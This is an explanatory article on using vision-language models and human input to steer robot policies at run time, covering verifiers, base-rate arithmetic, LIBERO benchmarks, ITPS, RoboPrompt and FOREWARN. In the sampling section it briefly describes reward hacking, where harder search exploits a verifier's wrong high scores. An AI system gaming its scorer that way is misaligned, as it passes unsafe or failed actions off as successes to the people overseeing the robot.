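# Vision-language models in the control loop of robot policies: how their judgements improve or endanger behaviour

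## How a learned robot policy is steered while it runs

Policy steering means changing which actions a trained robot controller, or base policy, executes at run time, without retraining it. Since 2025, researchers have increasingly used a separate vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text and answers in text, to steer the base policy. Evidence about whether this helps robots finish their tasks does not establish whether it keeps them from doing harm along the way.

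In *From Foresight to Forethought*, Wu, Tian and colleagues (2025) trained a robot arm's policy on 100 demonstrations, which a person gave by moving the arm by remote control. The policy can pick up a cup by the handle, or by the rim with the gripper's fingers inside. If the cup holds water for a guest, the arm has to use the handle because the rim grasp puts the gripper in the drink, but the rim is the better choice if the handle is covered in oil. Without steering, the arm served the guest properly in about 30% of trials. In the others, it might knock the cup over or lift it the wrong way.

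The arm could already produce the right motion but did so too rarely. Rewording the request could not have fixed this, because the policy's only inputs were two camera views and the arm's own position. It could not receive the words "for the guest".

### Why one policy holds several behaviours

Imitation learning trains a controller on recorded demonstrations. The simplest form is ordinary regression, in which the network receives the robot's sensor readings at each moment of a recording and learns to output the action the person took. This can fail when people do the same task in different ways. *Diffusion Policy* (Chi, Xu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an arm that can reach a block by going round it to the left or to the right. A network trained to minimise squared error does best by outputting the average of the demonstrated actions, which here would send the arm straight into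 the block. *Hyper-DP3* (2026), a paper on making learned policies smaller, lists unsafe behaviour among the results of this averaging.

Chi and colleagues avoid the problem by generating actions from noise. During training, their program takes a demonstrated action sequence, adds Gaussian noise at a randomly chosen level, and scores the network on how well it predicts the noise that went in. At run time the procedure runs backwards. It starts from a sequence of pure noise and repeats one update:

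x(k−1) = α · ( x(k) − γ · ε(x(k), k, o) + z )

Here x(k) is the action sequence with k refinement steps left, o is the current observation, ε is the network's estimate of the noise in the sequence, γ sets how much of that estimate to subtract, α is a scaling factor, and z is a small amount of fresh noise. The starting sequence and z are both random, and this randomness determines which behaviour the policy produces, such as whether it takes the left-hand or right-hand route in the block task. The policy learned both routes and kept to one within each run, whereas two earlier methods favoured one side and a third failed to commit to either. Ten refinement steps took 0.1 seconds on an ordinary graphics card.

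The policy produces a short sequence of actions at once, called an action chunk. The robot executes part of the chunk and takes new images, and then the policy generates the next chunk.

Flow matching is a close relative of this method. Black, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *π0*, train a network to output a velocity, meaning the direction in which a noisy chunk has to move to become a demonstrated one. Generation then follows the velocity v in small steps of size δ:

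A(τ+δ) = A(τ) + δ · v(A(τ), o)

The action chunk A is pure noise at τ = 0 and finished at τ = 1. The robot model π0 covers this interval in ten steps of 0.1 and produces 50 actions, or one second of motion at its top rate of 50 actions a second. No noise is added during these steps, so for a given input the starting noise alone determines which behaviour the robot performs.

π0 is also a vision-language-action model (VLA), a robot policy built on a VLM that outputs motor actions from images and an instruction. Black and colleagues took a VLM with 3 billion parameters, attached a smaller network that generates the chunks, and trained the whole on more than 10,000 hours of robot data. A VLA, unlike the mug policy, does receive the instruction, and one might expect that to settle which behaviour to use. It does so only in part. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, warn that naive training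 on varied recordings still leads a VLA to average over different strategies. Their remedy is to label the recordings with the manner of execution as well as the task: its speed, its quality on a scale from 1 to 5, and whether the robot made a mistake. An operator can then ask for a fast, high-quality, error-free run. Such labels help with distinctions that somebody thought to annotate before training. An oily handle is unlikely to be among them.

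By late 2026 a VLM can also control a robot arm without a base policy. In *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave general-purpose models camera images and had them output the gripper's next position. GPT-6 Astra, at its maximum reasoning effort, completed 80.6% of episodes on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks. This approach is slow because the model has to reason before each move, which takes about 4.3 seconds for the 27-billion-parameter model that Tang and colleagues trained, even on a fast data-centre chip. Steering is attractive partly because it keeps the base policy's quick, practised motions and the VLM only has to choose among them.

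### Predicting an outcome and judging it

Wu and colleagues state the steering problem as follows. At time t the robot has an observation o_t and an instruction ℓ. The base policy supplies K candidates, which are action sequences sampled for the same moment. The robot should execute

a* = arg max over a in {a₁, …, a_K} of E[ R(o; ℓ) ], where o ~ P(· | o_t, a)

P describes what the cameras and sensors may record if the robot executes a. R scores how well that record fits the instruction. The expectation E averages over possible outcomes, since the same motion may lift a cup one time and tip it over the next. Many good outcomes can outweigh a rare accident in this average unless R penalises the accident heavily.

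The verifier is whatever supplies the scores, and best-of-N selection means sampling N candidates and executing the one with the highest score. The verifier need not be a VLM. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue et al., 2026) surveys roughly 150 robot verifiers, including human judges, hand-written rules and learned value functions.

The formula requires predicting what will follow from a candidate and judging whether that outcome is wanted. Wu and colleagues propose using the VLM only for the judging. A candidate in their set-up is a list of 64 successive gripper positions and rotations, and VLMs have seen very little data of that kind in training. But a model trained on ordinary text can identify what is wrong when the outcome is described as "The robot's fingers are in the guest's water".

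This division of labour reflects a more general claim, that judging a solution is easier than producing one. *The Future of Facts* (2026) traces the idea to psychology, where people recognise things they cannot recall, and to the distinction in computer science between finding a solution and checking it. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) examine it for language models in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*. Developers often get better results by training a reward model on human preferences and then training the language model against it than by training the language model on the preferences directly, even though the extra step can only lose information. Swamy and colleagues prove that under ideal conditions, with exact optimisation and with reward models and policies drawn from equivalent classes, both methods reach the same solution, so the practical advantage of using a reward model must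 have another explanation.

The explanation that fared best in experiments on text summarisation is that a good verifier is often a simpler function than a good generator. A simpler function takes less data to learn, and once a developer has learned the verifier, the search for a generator can be limited to those that are optimal for some simple verifier. For robots, this suggests that a modest set of labelled examples may be enough to train a judge, even where training a policy that always picks the right grasp would take many more.

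The argument that a verifier is easier to learn than a generator applies only to judging, so predicting outcomes remains as hard as before. It also depends on the problem, since *The Future of Facts* cites work on tasks where models generate better than they verify. Robots are a difficult case because a verifier must infer the physical state from imperfect sensors and, as Wan and colleagues point out, often judge before the task is over, whereas a proof checker can read the complete proof. Even a verifier that is far easier to learn than a generator can be wrong too often to rely on when a robot is handling hot coffee.

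### Where a VLM can enter the loop

The most direct place for a VLM to intervene is after generation, when it can select among the policy's finished candidates. FOREWARN, the system that Wu and colleagues built for the mug, does this. Selection limits the robot to motions that the base policy produced, which gives some protection against strange behaviour but also means the VLM cannot supply a motion that no candidate contains.

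Guidance acts earlier than selection, while the chunk is still partly noise. In *VLS* (Liu, Singh and colleagues, 2026), a VLM writes a scoring function as a short program, which is used to push the generator towards higher scores at each refinement step. For a flow-matching policy, this only requires replacing the velocity v with v + λ·g, where g is the gradient of the score with respect to the actions and λ sets the strength of the push. *VLS* argues that selection is less efficient because a verdict on a finished candidate carries little information, so a robot that must meet a fine spatial constraint wastes many samples before one fits. However, if the score is badly written, a strong push may carry the arm away from anything a person demonstrated.

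A third way to steer a policy, if it accepts language, is to change the text it receives. In π0.7, a separate high-level model can turn "clean the kitchen" into a more immediate step such as "open the fridge door", and a person can give similar steps to coach the robot through using an unfamiliar appliance. A VLM may also compare the written step with the candidate motions and discard any that don't match.

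Finally, the VLM can stop the robot or call for a person. A runtime monitor is a system that watches an execution and raises an alarm when it predicts failure or danger. Wan and colleagues describe Sentinel, which combines a check for erratic changes in the policy's planned actions with a VLM that judges whether the task is still progressing. They also describe KnowNo, which is built on a language model and asks for human help when several actions remain plausible. A false alarm halts an execution that would have succeeded, but stopping allows the system to reject every candidate, which it cannot do by choosing the best one.

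### Sampling, false acceptance and base rates

Sampling several candidates and using a verifier to choose among them can raise the success rate without changing the policy. For example, if 30% of a policy's samples are good, the probability that at least one of six independent samples is good is 1 − 0.7⁶ ≈ 0.88. A perfect verifier, which always picks a good sample when there is one, would therefore raise the success rate from 30% to 88%.

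Real samples may vary less than those in the example, because a policy sampled six times in the same situation may produce much the same action each time. Wu and colleagues get more varied options by drawing 100 samples and merging them into six distinct candidates. The example's larger assumption is that the verifier is perfect.

Suppose instead that the verifier accepts 90% of good candidates and 20% of bad ones (these numbers are also invented). Accepting a candidate that fails or does harm is called a false acceptance. Out of 1,000 candidates from the same policy, 300 are good and 700 are bad. The verifier accepts 270 of the good ones and 140 of the bad ones, so 66% of the accepted candidates are good. If the policy hardly ever does the task right, and only 20 of its 1,000 candidates are good, the same verifier accepts 18 good candidates and 196 of the 980 bad ones, so only 8% of the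 accepted candidates are good.

The verifier is equally accurate in both cases, but the base rate, the share of good candidates before anyone judges them, differs. Even in the second case the verifier improves the odds, from 2% to 8%, but it is dangerous to let the robot move whenever the verifier approves an action. With six independent candidates, the verifier would accept at least one about 76% of the time, so the robot would usually have an approved action to execute, and that action would be wrong about eleven times in twelve. Plain best-of-N is worse because it has no threshold. It executes the top-scoring candidate even when all six are bad, and here all six are bad 89% of the time. Steering a robot is therefore dangerous when its policy cannot do the task, and this is also when stopping matters most.

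Drawing more samples does not fix this. If the system resamples until the verifier accepts a candidate, that candidate is good with probability 66% in the first example and 8% in the second, however many samples it takes. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this effect in language models that write code. They used unit tests rather than VLMs as verifiers, and a much more thorough set of tests to determine which programs were correct. The weaker the model, the larger the share of its passing programs that were wrong, as expected from base rates. Some weaker models could not match a single attempt by a strong model, no matter how many attempts they made.

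Stroebl and colleagues also accounted for the harm of false acceptance by giving each correct program a value of 1 and each wrong program that passed a penalty of up to 8. The best number of attempts was often five or fewer, even when computation carried no penalty, because the problems that need many attempts are also those where a wrong program is most likely to pass. When the penalty was high enough, the best number for a weak model was zero. The higher penalties seem more relevant to physical work, because a reviewer may still catch a hidden bug in a program, but a robot cannot undo sweeping a glass off the table.

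These calculations all assume that the verifier makes mistakes at fixed rates. But a harder search can raise those rates by finding more of the options that the verifier wrongly scores highly, a failure that researchers call reward hacking.

### The LIBERO benchmarks

Much of the evidence on steering comes from LIBERO, a simulated benchmark built to study how robots carry knowledge from one task to the next (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023). It contains 130 tasks, such as opening a drawer and putting a bowl in it, with 50 human demonstrations for each. Three suites of ten tasks vary the spatial layout, the objects or the goal. The remaining 100 tasks mix these variations, and ten of them, known as LIBERO-Long, require longer sequences of actions. An episode ends in success once the simulator's internal state meets every condition set for the task, for instance that the bowl is in the drawer.

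High scores on LIBERO are weaker evidence of a policy's ability than they appear. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that the test tasks are the training tasks with objects shifted by barely visible amounts. When they moved objects further, swapped them, reworded instructions or changed goals, models that had scored above 90% fell to zero in some conditions. A policy still closed its gripper on the empty spot when the target object was gone, and it carried out nearly the same motion as before when its instruction was a string of random letters. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) varies seven other conditions and finds that some reduce success much more than others. OpenVLA-OFT, a widely used VLA, kept an average success rate of 93.3% when the background changed but only 31.9% when the arm started from a different position.

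These variants provide a real example similar to the invented 2% policy. Tang and colleagues report that π0.5, the successor to π0, completes 96.9% of standard LIBERO episodes but only 0.75% when a familiar scene comes with an instruction for a different task. It tends to perform the task it practised in that scene. An episode success rate is not exactly the share of good samples at one moment, but if 0.75% of candidates were good, only about 3% of those accepted by the invented verifier above would be good. Drawing more samples would probably repeat the practised motion. The model that Tang and colleagues trained to control the robot directly reached 57.4% under the same change, which suggests that for some failures a different generator would help more than a better verifier.

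The benchmark also doesn't measure safety. It checks whether the bowl ended up in the drawer, but not what the arm struck on the way there. An execution that completes the task but breaks a safety constraint, called an unsafe success, therefore counts as a full success. Two extensions from June 2026 try to measure safety as well. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) uses a list of constraints, such as a limit on contact force, and records the share of episodes that break each one at least once. *LIBERO-Safety* (2026) generates scenes with physical and semantic hazards, and finds that more varied training data makes policies safer but doesn't close the gap between completing a task and completing it safely. It too runs only in simulation, where contact forces are approximate and no person reaches unexpectedly across the table. Wan and colleagues compared the benchmarks that score safety separately from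 success, and found that on all of them the policies that complete more tasks are not safer.

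## Steering by human clicks, sketches and nudges (ITPS)

In *Inference-Time Policy Steering through Human Interactions* (2024), Wang, Wang and colleagues at MIT and NVIDIA froze a trained policy and let a user redirect it while it ran, by clicking on an object in the camera view, sketching a path or pushing the arm. Later VLM systems use the basic arrangement of this framework, ITPS. The motive was practical. Yanwei Wang, the lead author, said in MIT News' *Robotic helper making mistakes?* that people who buy a household robot won't collect data and retrain a network when the robot reaches for the wrong bowl, but they will want a simple way to correct it.

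Human input also tests steering separately from a VLM's judgement. When a VLM steers a robot and the robot fails, the VLM may have misread the scene or the request. The ITPS users knew which bowl they wanted, so apart from imprecise clicks, failures came from turning that choice into motion.

### From a gesture to a distance

A trajectory τ is a list of planned states s₁, …, s_T, here positions in space. Each kind of input z defines a distance ξ(τ, z), which is small when the plan agrees with what the user indicated. For a click, a depth camera converts the chosen pixel into a point z in three dimensions, and the distance is the average over the whole plan:

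ξ(τ, z) = (1/T) · Σ ‖s_t − z‖

For a sketch, the program resamples the drawn line to T points and compares the plan with it position by position, so the shape of the route counts as well as its destination:

ξ(τ, z) = Σ ‖s_t − z_t‖

For a physical correction, the distance is 0 if s_t = z_t for the first k steps and infinite otherwise, which amounts to overwriting the start of the plan with the motion the user imposed. Wang told MIT News that physical correction is the most direct way to express an intention, because a click or a line on a flat image loses some information about three-dimensional space.

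None of these formulas accounts for walls, the grip on the bowl or whether the microwave door is open, so that knowledge has to come from the policy. Wang and colleagues therefore scored every method on two measures. Alignment is how well the motion matches the user's input, measured either as a distance or as the share of trials in which the robot goes for the intended object. Constraint satisfaction is the share of motions that are physically valid, meaning they avoid collisions or complete the grasp and placement.

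### Six methods

Random sampling is the baseline. The policy generates a trajectory in the usual way and the user's input has no effect.

Output perturbation also starts from an ordinary sample, but it replaces the first k steps with the user's correction and has the policy continue from the arm's resulting position. Up to step k, the robot follows the correction exactly. After that, its behaviour is not guaranteed, because the user may have moved the arm to a position that appears in none of the demonstrations.

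Post-hoc ranking is best-of-N selection with a person's click or sketch as the verifier. The robot executes the trajectory in the batch with the smallest ξ.

The other three methods change how a diffusion policy generates its motion. Biased initialisation starts the denoising from a noisy copy of the click or sketch instead of pure noise. The policy then denoises as usual, so the motion may still drift away from the user's input.

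Guided diffusion applies the user's input at every step. It adds the gradient of ξ to the noise estimate ε in the denoising update:

τ(i−1) = α · ( τ(i) − γ · [ ε(τ(i), i) + β · ∇ξ(τ(i), z) ] ) + σ · η

Here i is the noise level, σ · η is the fresh noise, and α and γ have the same roles as in Diffusion Policy. The guide ratio β sets how strongly the user's input steers the motion. Guided diffusion can produce motions that random sampling would miss, including some that the policy would never produce on its own.

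Stochastic sampling uses the same combined step but repeats it M times at each noise level before moving on to the next. After every repetition except the last, the program estimates the finished trajectory and adds noise to return it to the same level. The change takes four lines of code but multiplies the number of passes through the network by M, and Wang and colleagues list this added computation as a limitation.

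### Why the repetition matters

Let p be the policy's distribution over finished trajectories, which is high for motions like those in the demonstrations, and let q(τ) ∝ exp(−ξ(τ, z)), which is high for motions close to the user's input. The user wants a motion that is likely under both distributions, so the right target is their product, p·q. *Reduce, Reuse, Recycle* (Du, Durkan and colleagues, 2023), the study of generative models from which ITPS takes its sampler, likens a product to the intersection of two sets and a mixture (a weighted sum) to their union.

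In an invented example, a policy's distribution p gives a 50% chance of reaching for the left bowl, 50% for the right bowl and zero for the empty table between them. A user carelessly clicks on the table, nearer the left bowl, so q is 0.3 for the left bowl, 0.1 for the right and 0.6 for the table. Multiplying p by q and rescaling gives 75% for the left bowl, 25% for the right and zero for the table. Averaging p and q gives 40%, 30% and 30%, so the robot would reach for the empty table in 30% of trials. Averaging can produce invalid motions because a high q makes a motion likely even where p is zero.

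Guided diffusion does not sample exactly from the product of p and q, even though each guided step adds their two gradients and log(p·q) = log p + log q. Diffusion moves through less and less blurred versions of a distribution, so the correct gradient at noise level i is that of the product after blurring. The guided step instead uses the gradient of q times an already blurred p, which is a different distribution. Du and colleagues attribute the bad samples to this mismatch and conclude that the sampler is at fault, not the models being combined.

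Their remedy keeps the easy gradient and gives the sample time to settle. At noise level zero, the blurred p is p itself, so the sequence of distributions that the guided step uses ends at the right product. A random walk that repeatedly steps along a gradient and adds a little noise will, after enough steps, visit regions in proportion to their probability under the corresponding distribution. Stochastic sampling runs a short walk of this kind at each noise level. It is approximate because M is small and the sampler omits the correction that would make the walk exact.

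Wang and colleagues describe guided diffusion as sampling approximately from the sum of the policy and objective distributions. This is mathematically imprecise. Du and colleagues show that adding gradients does not sample correctly from the product of two distributions, but they also point out that it cannot produce a true mixture, which is what sampling from a sum would require. The description does fit the toy example in ITPS, where guided samples gather around the user's point even though the policy has no data there.

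Du and Song (2025), whose later system *DynaGuide* steers with a learned model of outcomes, attribute the damage to errors in the noise predictor. A strong gradient pushes the unfinished plan into a region where the predictor was not trained, and its errors compound over the remaining steps. They adopted the repeated step and found that it let them steer harder before the trajectories became incoherent.

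Even exact sampling from the product protects only against motions that p rules out. If no demonstration included a glass on the table, the policy may assign a path through the glass as high a probability as any other.

### Mazes and blocks

The first test used a simulated maze. Wang and colleagues trained a diffusion policy on 4 million steps of collision-free wandering, then gave it 100 sketches, some of which ran through walls. Each sketch steered a batch of 32 trajectories.

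| Method | Distance to sketch, closest trajectory | Distance to sketch, average | Trajectories that collide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 0.27 | 0.28 | 1% |
| Output perturbation | 0.16 | 0.28 | 2% |
| Post-hoc ranking | 0.16 | 0.28 | 1% |
| Biased initialisation | 0.11 | 0.14 | 6% |
| Guided diffusion | 0.11 | 0.18 | 6% |
| Stochastic sampling | 0.10 | 0.12 | 1% |

Guided diffusion brought the trajectories closer to the sketches but made collisions six times as common. Stochastic sampling brought the trajectories even closer and kept collisions at the unsteered rate, as expected from the argument about products.

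Steering depends heavily on variety in the base policy. The second type of policy, the action chunking transformer (ACT), produced nearly identical trajectories each time, so ranking them left the distance unchanged at 0.26. Overwriting ACT's first steps raised collisions from 16% to 35%.

The next experiment used a simulated arm that stacks four blocks in a random order. Users wearing virtual-reality headsets watched its plans and drew a three-dimensional path towards the block they wanted. With post-hoc ranking, the arm went for the right block in 33% of trials and never failed to pick and place a block. With guidance at all 100 denoising steps, it went for the right block in 86% of trials, but picked and placed it successfully in only 15% and failed in the other 71%.

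When guidance was switched off for the last 50 steps, 83% of trials were aligned and 84% were valid. Trials were both aligned and valid 67% of the time, compared with 33% for ranking and 15% for full guidance. The early steps settle the coarse shape of a motion, including which block it leads to, and the late steps settle the details. The user's sketch was useful for choosing the block but harmful as a guide to how to move. Under full guidance the arm copied the sketch's curve, whereas with half guidance it returned to the straight approach it had learned.

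### The real kitchen

For the last experiment, Wang and colleagues used a real arm in a toy kitchen, with 60 demonstrations of putting a bowl in the microwave and 60 of putting it in the sink. The user saw which skill the policy was about to perform and tried to switch it to another by clicking or by pushing the arm. An execution counted as valid only if it succeeded physically and followed a possible order. For example, the robot had to open the microwave door before putting the bowl in.

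| Method | Input | Intended skill | Valid execution | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | none | 38% | 90% | 34% |
| Guided diffusion | click | 37% | 82% | 32% |
| Stochastic sampling | click | 71% | 73% | 55% |
| Output perturbation | push | 89% | 37% | 30% |

Stochastic sampling raised the share of trials that were both intended and valid from 34% to 55%. This is a gain of 21 percentage points, or roughly 60% in relative terms, though MIT News reported it as a success rate "21 percent higher". Guided diffusion did not help, because it left the behaviour unchanged at a low guide ratio and produced incoherent motion at a higher one.

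Stochastic sampling raised the failure rate on a real robot from 10% without steering to 27%, though it had no such drawback in the maze. The web page for *Inference-Time Policy Steering through Human Interactions* (2025) notes that the kitchen policy offers alternatives only in a few parts of the task, which is one likely reason for the increase. If the user clicks after the arm has passed one of those parts, the policy may not have learned any motion that goes near the click.

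Pushing the arm gave users the most control but the worst overall result. The robot attempted the intended skill in 89% of all trials but succeeded at it in 30%, slightly less often than when nobody intervened. When it attempted the intended skill, it failed about 11% of the time without steering, 23% with stochastic sampling and 66% after a push. The comparison isn't perfectly clean, since the input and the method changed together. Still, these users knew what they wanted, and following their pushes made the robot more likely to fail. A VLM with perfect judgement of every scene would face the same problem if its preferences pulled the arm away from motions the policy had learned.

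These failures may not all have been dangerous, since only the maze experiment measured collisions. The kitchen experiment counts a gripper that closes beside the bowl the same as one that knocks it to the floor, so its figures show that steering can make execution less reliable but not how much harm would follow. Users can supply some of the missing constraints. In a demonstration on the same web page, they draw black lines that a simulated pushing policy should avoid and grey lines that it should follow, but this only covers hazards that the user has noticed.

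### RoboPrompt

In *RoboPrompt*, Zou, Shi and colleagues (2026) object that ITPS can only reweight motions in the policy's own distribution. A robot in trouble may need a motion that the policy never learned. This limitation comes from aiming for a product, since staying close to p prevents some recoveries as well as strange behaviour. RoboPrompt therefore gives the user's input priority over the policy at first, then returns control to the policy over the course of the following action chunks.

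It does this in two stages. First, a small VLA with 0.77 billion parameters turns a point, a drawn trace or a rough verbal direction into a complete chunk, called an action draft. Zou and colleagues trained the VLA on 500 recordings of a robot moving about. They made the training inputs by projecting the gripper's upcoming path onto the camera image, as if a person had drawn it in advance, then shifting and rescaling it at random because people draw imprecisely.

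The base policy then refines the draft a. In the basic version, the program mixes the draft with random noise ε,

z = (1 − γ) · a + γ · ε,

and the policy denoises the result. At γ = 0 the robot executes the draft unchanged, and at γ = 1 it ignores the user. The value of γ rises with each new chunk, so one sketch can influence several chunks before the policy takes over. This resembles biased initialisation, with a plausible robot motion in place of the raw sketch.

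In practice γ gives poor control, because even a few denoising steps can change the draft sharply. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Robotic Generalist Policies via Flow Reversal Steering*, had also found partial noising hard to tune. They instead run a flow-matching policy's velocity backwards from a rough motion to recover the starting noise that would produce it. Running forwards again in a limited number of steps gives a similar motion, shifted towards what the policy normally does. RoboPrompt blends this recovered noise with fresh random noise, so that control passes from user to policy nearly evenly across noise levels.

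Zou and colleagues tested the system on a real robot arm that had to move bread from a bowl to a pot or to the left or right slot of a toaster. The demonstrations for all three targets had the same text instruction, so the text did not indicate which target was intended. In the results below, "task progress" includes credit for partly completed tasks.

| Base policy | Interventions that the robot followed | Progress without steering | Progress with steering, by target |
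|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 99.4% | 59.6% | 72.4% to 89.8% |
| Diffusion Policy | 97.1% | 46.5% | 58.0% to 71.3% |
| FastWAM, built on a video model | 100% | 46.2% | 52.3% to 62.3% |

Steering helped every policy, with an average of two to five interventions per trial. Obedience still did not guarantee success, as FastWAM followed every prompt but made only 52% to 62% progress. Following a prompt is also an easier standard to meet than alignment in the ITPS kitchen, since the arm only has to move in the indicated direction. Zou and colleagues did not measure collisions or other safety violations, so we cannot tell from their results whether giving the user priority makes the robot more or less dangerous.

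They also used the corrected runs to retrain the policies. After two or three rounds, π0.5's average success over three tasks had risen by 15.5%, and the number of interventions had fallen from 2.86 to 1.60. On the bread task, averaged over all three policies, interventions fell from 2.60 to 0.47. Training on 20 successful runs chosen at random made the arm jerkier than training on 20 that resembled expert demonstrations, because successful runs can still include hesitation and repeated grasping.

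### Studies with ordinary users

Wang and colleagues left a user study for future work. RoboPrompt includes a small one, in which six newcomers each made five attempts at the bread task after a five-minute introduction. They made about as much progress as experienced users but intervened more often, mainly because experienced users knew the policy and could prevent failures.

Larger studies cover related systems in which the user holds a joystick or gamepad. *SAPS* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) combined a person's commands with π0.5's actions and recruited 14 people, 13 of whom took part in the trials on a real arm. In those trials, the success rate was 77.4% when the user could take over completely, 34.5% with manual control alone and 8.3% with the policy alone. The researchers ended a trial as soon as the arm knocked anything over, so those accidents count as failures.

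Another version of SAPS averages the user's command with the policy's. Zhou, Yang and colleagues acknowledge a familiar problem with this: if the policy is going left around an obstacle and the user wants to go right, the averaged command can steer the robot into it. In simulation, equal averaging did no better than manual control, at 44%, while a version that gave the policy less weight when the two disagreed reached 75%.

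*Assistron* (Song, Fu and colleagues, 2026) treats the joystick command as evidence about the motion the user intends. It samples motions that are likely under both this evidence and the policy, which again means using the product of the two rather than an average. When users put a grape in a drawer, this gave shorter paths than averaging did. In a longer tidying task, 17 novices completed 91.3% of the steps with Assistron, 96.3% with the joystick alone and 13.7% by giving the VLA spoken instructions. Assistron took less mental and physical effort than the joystick, but users trusted it less.

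The policy's help may not reduce effort for the people who might need such a robot most. Zhou, Yang and colleagues also worked with a man with quadriplegia who had long experience of controlling robot arms. On the real arm, he succeeded equally often with and without the policy's help. He finished faster with it, but found it more work and preferred to control the arm without it.

These studies support correcting a fixed policy, but none of them tests the ITPS sampler with a group of ordinary users. The study with the interface most similar to that of ITPS is *AnyUser* (2026), in which 32 people, ten of them elderly, instructed household robots by sketching. They took about 50 to 70 seconds on average to specify a task, which is acceptable before a robot starts but far too slow for correcting it during the task, for example when a bowl is slipping. Even with a joystick, Assistron's users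 gave input for 56.5% of the task.

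## Choosing among predicted outcomes with a latent-aligned VLM (FOREWARN)

FOREWARN, which Wu and colleagues built for serving the cup of water, needs only a written instruction to steer the robot, so a person doesn't have to keep watching and correcting it. A learned model, called a world model, predicts the outcome of each candidate action sequence, and a VLM describes each outcome in a sentence, called a narration. The VLM then picks the candidate whose narration best fits the instruction.

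### Why a VLM struggles with motor commands

Showing the VLM the camera image and the candidate actions and asking which is best would be simpler. But the actions are lists of gripper positions and rotations, which don't specify whether the fingers will close on the cup's handle or its rim. To work that out, the VLM would have to place the path in the scene, find where it meets the cup and predict how the cup will react.

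Much newer models still show no clear advantage when they receive actions as raw numbers. In *Learning Low-Latency Action Verification for Frozen Vision-Language-Action Models*, Hsieh, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra choose between two candidates from π0.5. The models received eight numerical actions per candidate, along with the instruction, camera images and recent history. On four LIBERO tasks, neither model beat a small verifier trained on the policy's own successes and failures. The verifier reached 82.3% success, compared with 78.8% for the unsteered policy. The median decision took 27.7 seconds with GPT-5, 7.4 seconds with GPT-6 Astra and 0.7 seconds with the small verifier.

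This is a weak test of understanding, because two samples from a policy that usually succeeds may hardly differ. Tang and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra can also control a simulated arm by naming gripper positions, so the best models can now work with coordinates. When it controls the arm, though, it sees the result of each move before choosing the next, whereas a verifier has to predict the result of a whole sequence of moves.

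### From action sequence to narration

FOREWARN reduces 100 samples from the policy to six candidates by grouping them with a similarity measure that can match two paths even if one is faster than the other. The average motion of each group becomes a candidate. A behaviour that appears in only a few of the 100 samples can therefore get the same consideration as one that appears in most of them. Averaging also carries a risk familiar from ordinary regression, because the average of a group that mixes handle grasps with rim grasps may be neither kind of grasp.

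The world model is DreamerV3, an existing design that predicts compressed descriptions of a scene, or latent states. An encoder E turns the current observation into a latent state, and a dynamics model f predicts each following state from the previous one and the next action:

z(t) = E(o(t)),  ẑ(τ+1) ~ f(ẑ(τ), a(τ))

Repeating the second step gives 64 predicted states per candidate. During training, a decoder also turns latent states back into images, which makes it possible to compare them with what the cameras recorded. The training loss has three terms:

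L = 0.5 · L_dyn + 0.1 · L_rep + 1.0 · L_pred

L_dyn penalises the dynamics model when its predicted states differ from those the encoder computes from later observations. L_rep trains the encoder to produce states that are easier to predict, and L_pred penalises differences between decoded and recorded images.

A world model trained only on successes would have little basis for predicting a failure. Wu and colleagues therefore recorded 250 runs of the base policy on the real robot for each task, including failed ones, and added the 100 demonstrations. The robot has to make real mistakes, such as knocking over cups, before FOREWARN can learn to prevent them.

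A VLM cannot interpret these latent states without further training, because it has learned to work with vectors that represent words and pieces of images. Wu and colleagues' solution, which they call latent alignment, matches the world model's states with the VLM's vectors. It is unrelated to aligning an AI system's values with those of people.

The VLM is Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct, an open model from Meta with 11 billion parameters. Wu and colleagues replaced its image encoder with the world model. They kept 16 of the 64 predicted states, since neighbouring states are nearly identical, and used a single linear layer to convert each one into a vector of the size that the language part of the model takes as input. They then trained this layer and the VLM together to produce narrations that people had written for the recorded motions. For the VLM they used LoRA, which keeps the original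 weights fixed and trains small matrices added to them. The parameters trained this way amounted to only 0.27% of the total.

The written narrations had to be specific. "The robot grasps the cup by the handle" is useful for choosing between candidates, but "the robot grasps the cup" is not. Once the VLM has narrated all six outcomes, a second prompt gives it the instruction ℓ and the six sentences and asks for the best option:

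a* = arg max over a₁, …, a₆ of R( T(ẑᵢ); ℓ )

T turns the predicted states of candidate i into a narration, and R is the VLM's preference given the instruction. The VLM answers a multiple-choice question in ordinary language and never outputs R as a number. Its original training prepared it for this kind of task.

### Are the narrations accurate?

Wu and colleagues compared the narrations with what the robot did in two tasks, picking up the cup and picking up a bag of chips. The table gives the share of narrations that a human judge marked as correct.

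| Model and input | Cup | Bag | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| FOREWARN, latent states from the true future | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| FOREWARN, predicted latent states | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Llama, current image and actions as text | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| GPT-4o, images of the true future | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| GPT-4o, predicted images | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.35 |

The comparison with Llama is the best evidence for using a world model. Both systems started from the same VLM and learned from the same annotated recordings. The Llama version also had hints in its prompt about how to read the actions, but it described the outcome correctly less than half as often. It was trained with a tenth of the learning rate and lower numerical precision, but these differences seem unlikely to explain the whole gap.

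Even with images of what really happened, GPT-4o sometimes reported that the gripper held the edge of the bag when it held the middle, so prediction is only part of the difficulty. These errors do not establish that latent states are better than images, because FOREWARN was trained on these tasks and GPT-4o was not. Fine-tuning a VLM on images of the outcomes would have separated the effect of the training from that of the input, but Wu and colleagues did not do this.

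### Steering by an outdated criterion

The steering experiments added a third task, moving a fork into a bowl, and tested each system under two instructions per task. The training data used the first instruction, and the second reversed which behaviour was preferable:

- The robot first had to serve a cup of water to a guest, which favours the handle. The new instruction said that the handle was covered with oil, which favours the rim.
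- It first had to touch as little of the chip bag as possible to avoid crushing the contents. It then had to hold the bag as securely as possible, which favours squeezing the middle.
- It first had to keep the fork clean for eating. It then had to maximise contact with the fork, which favours gripping the tines.

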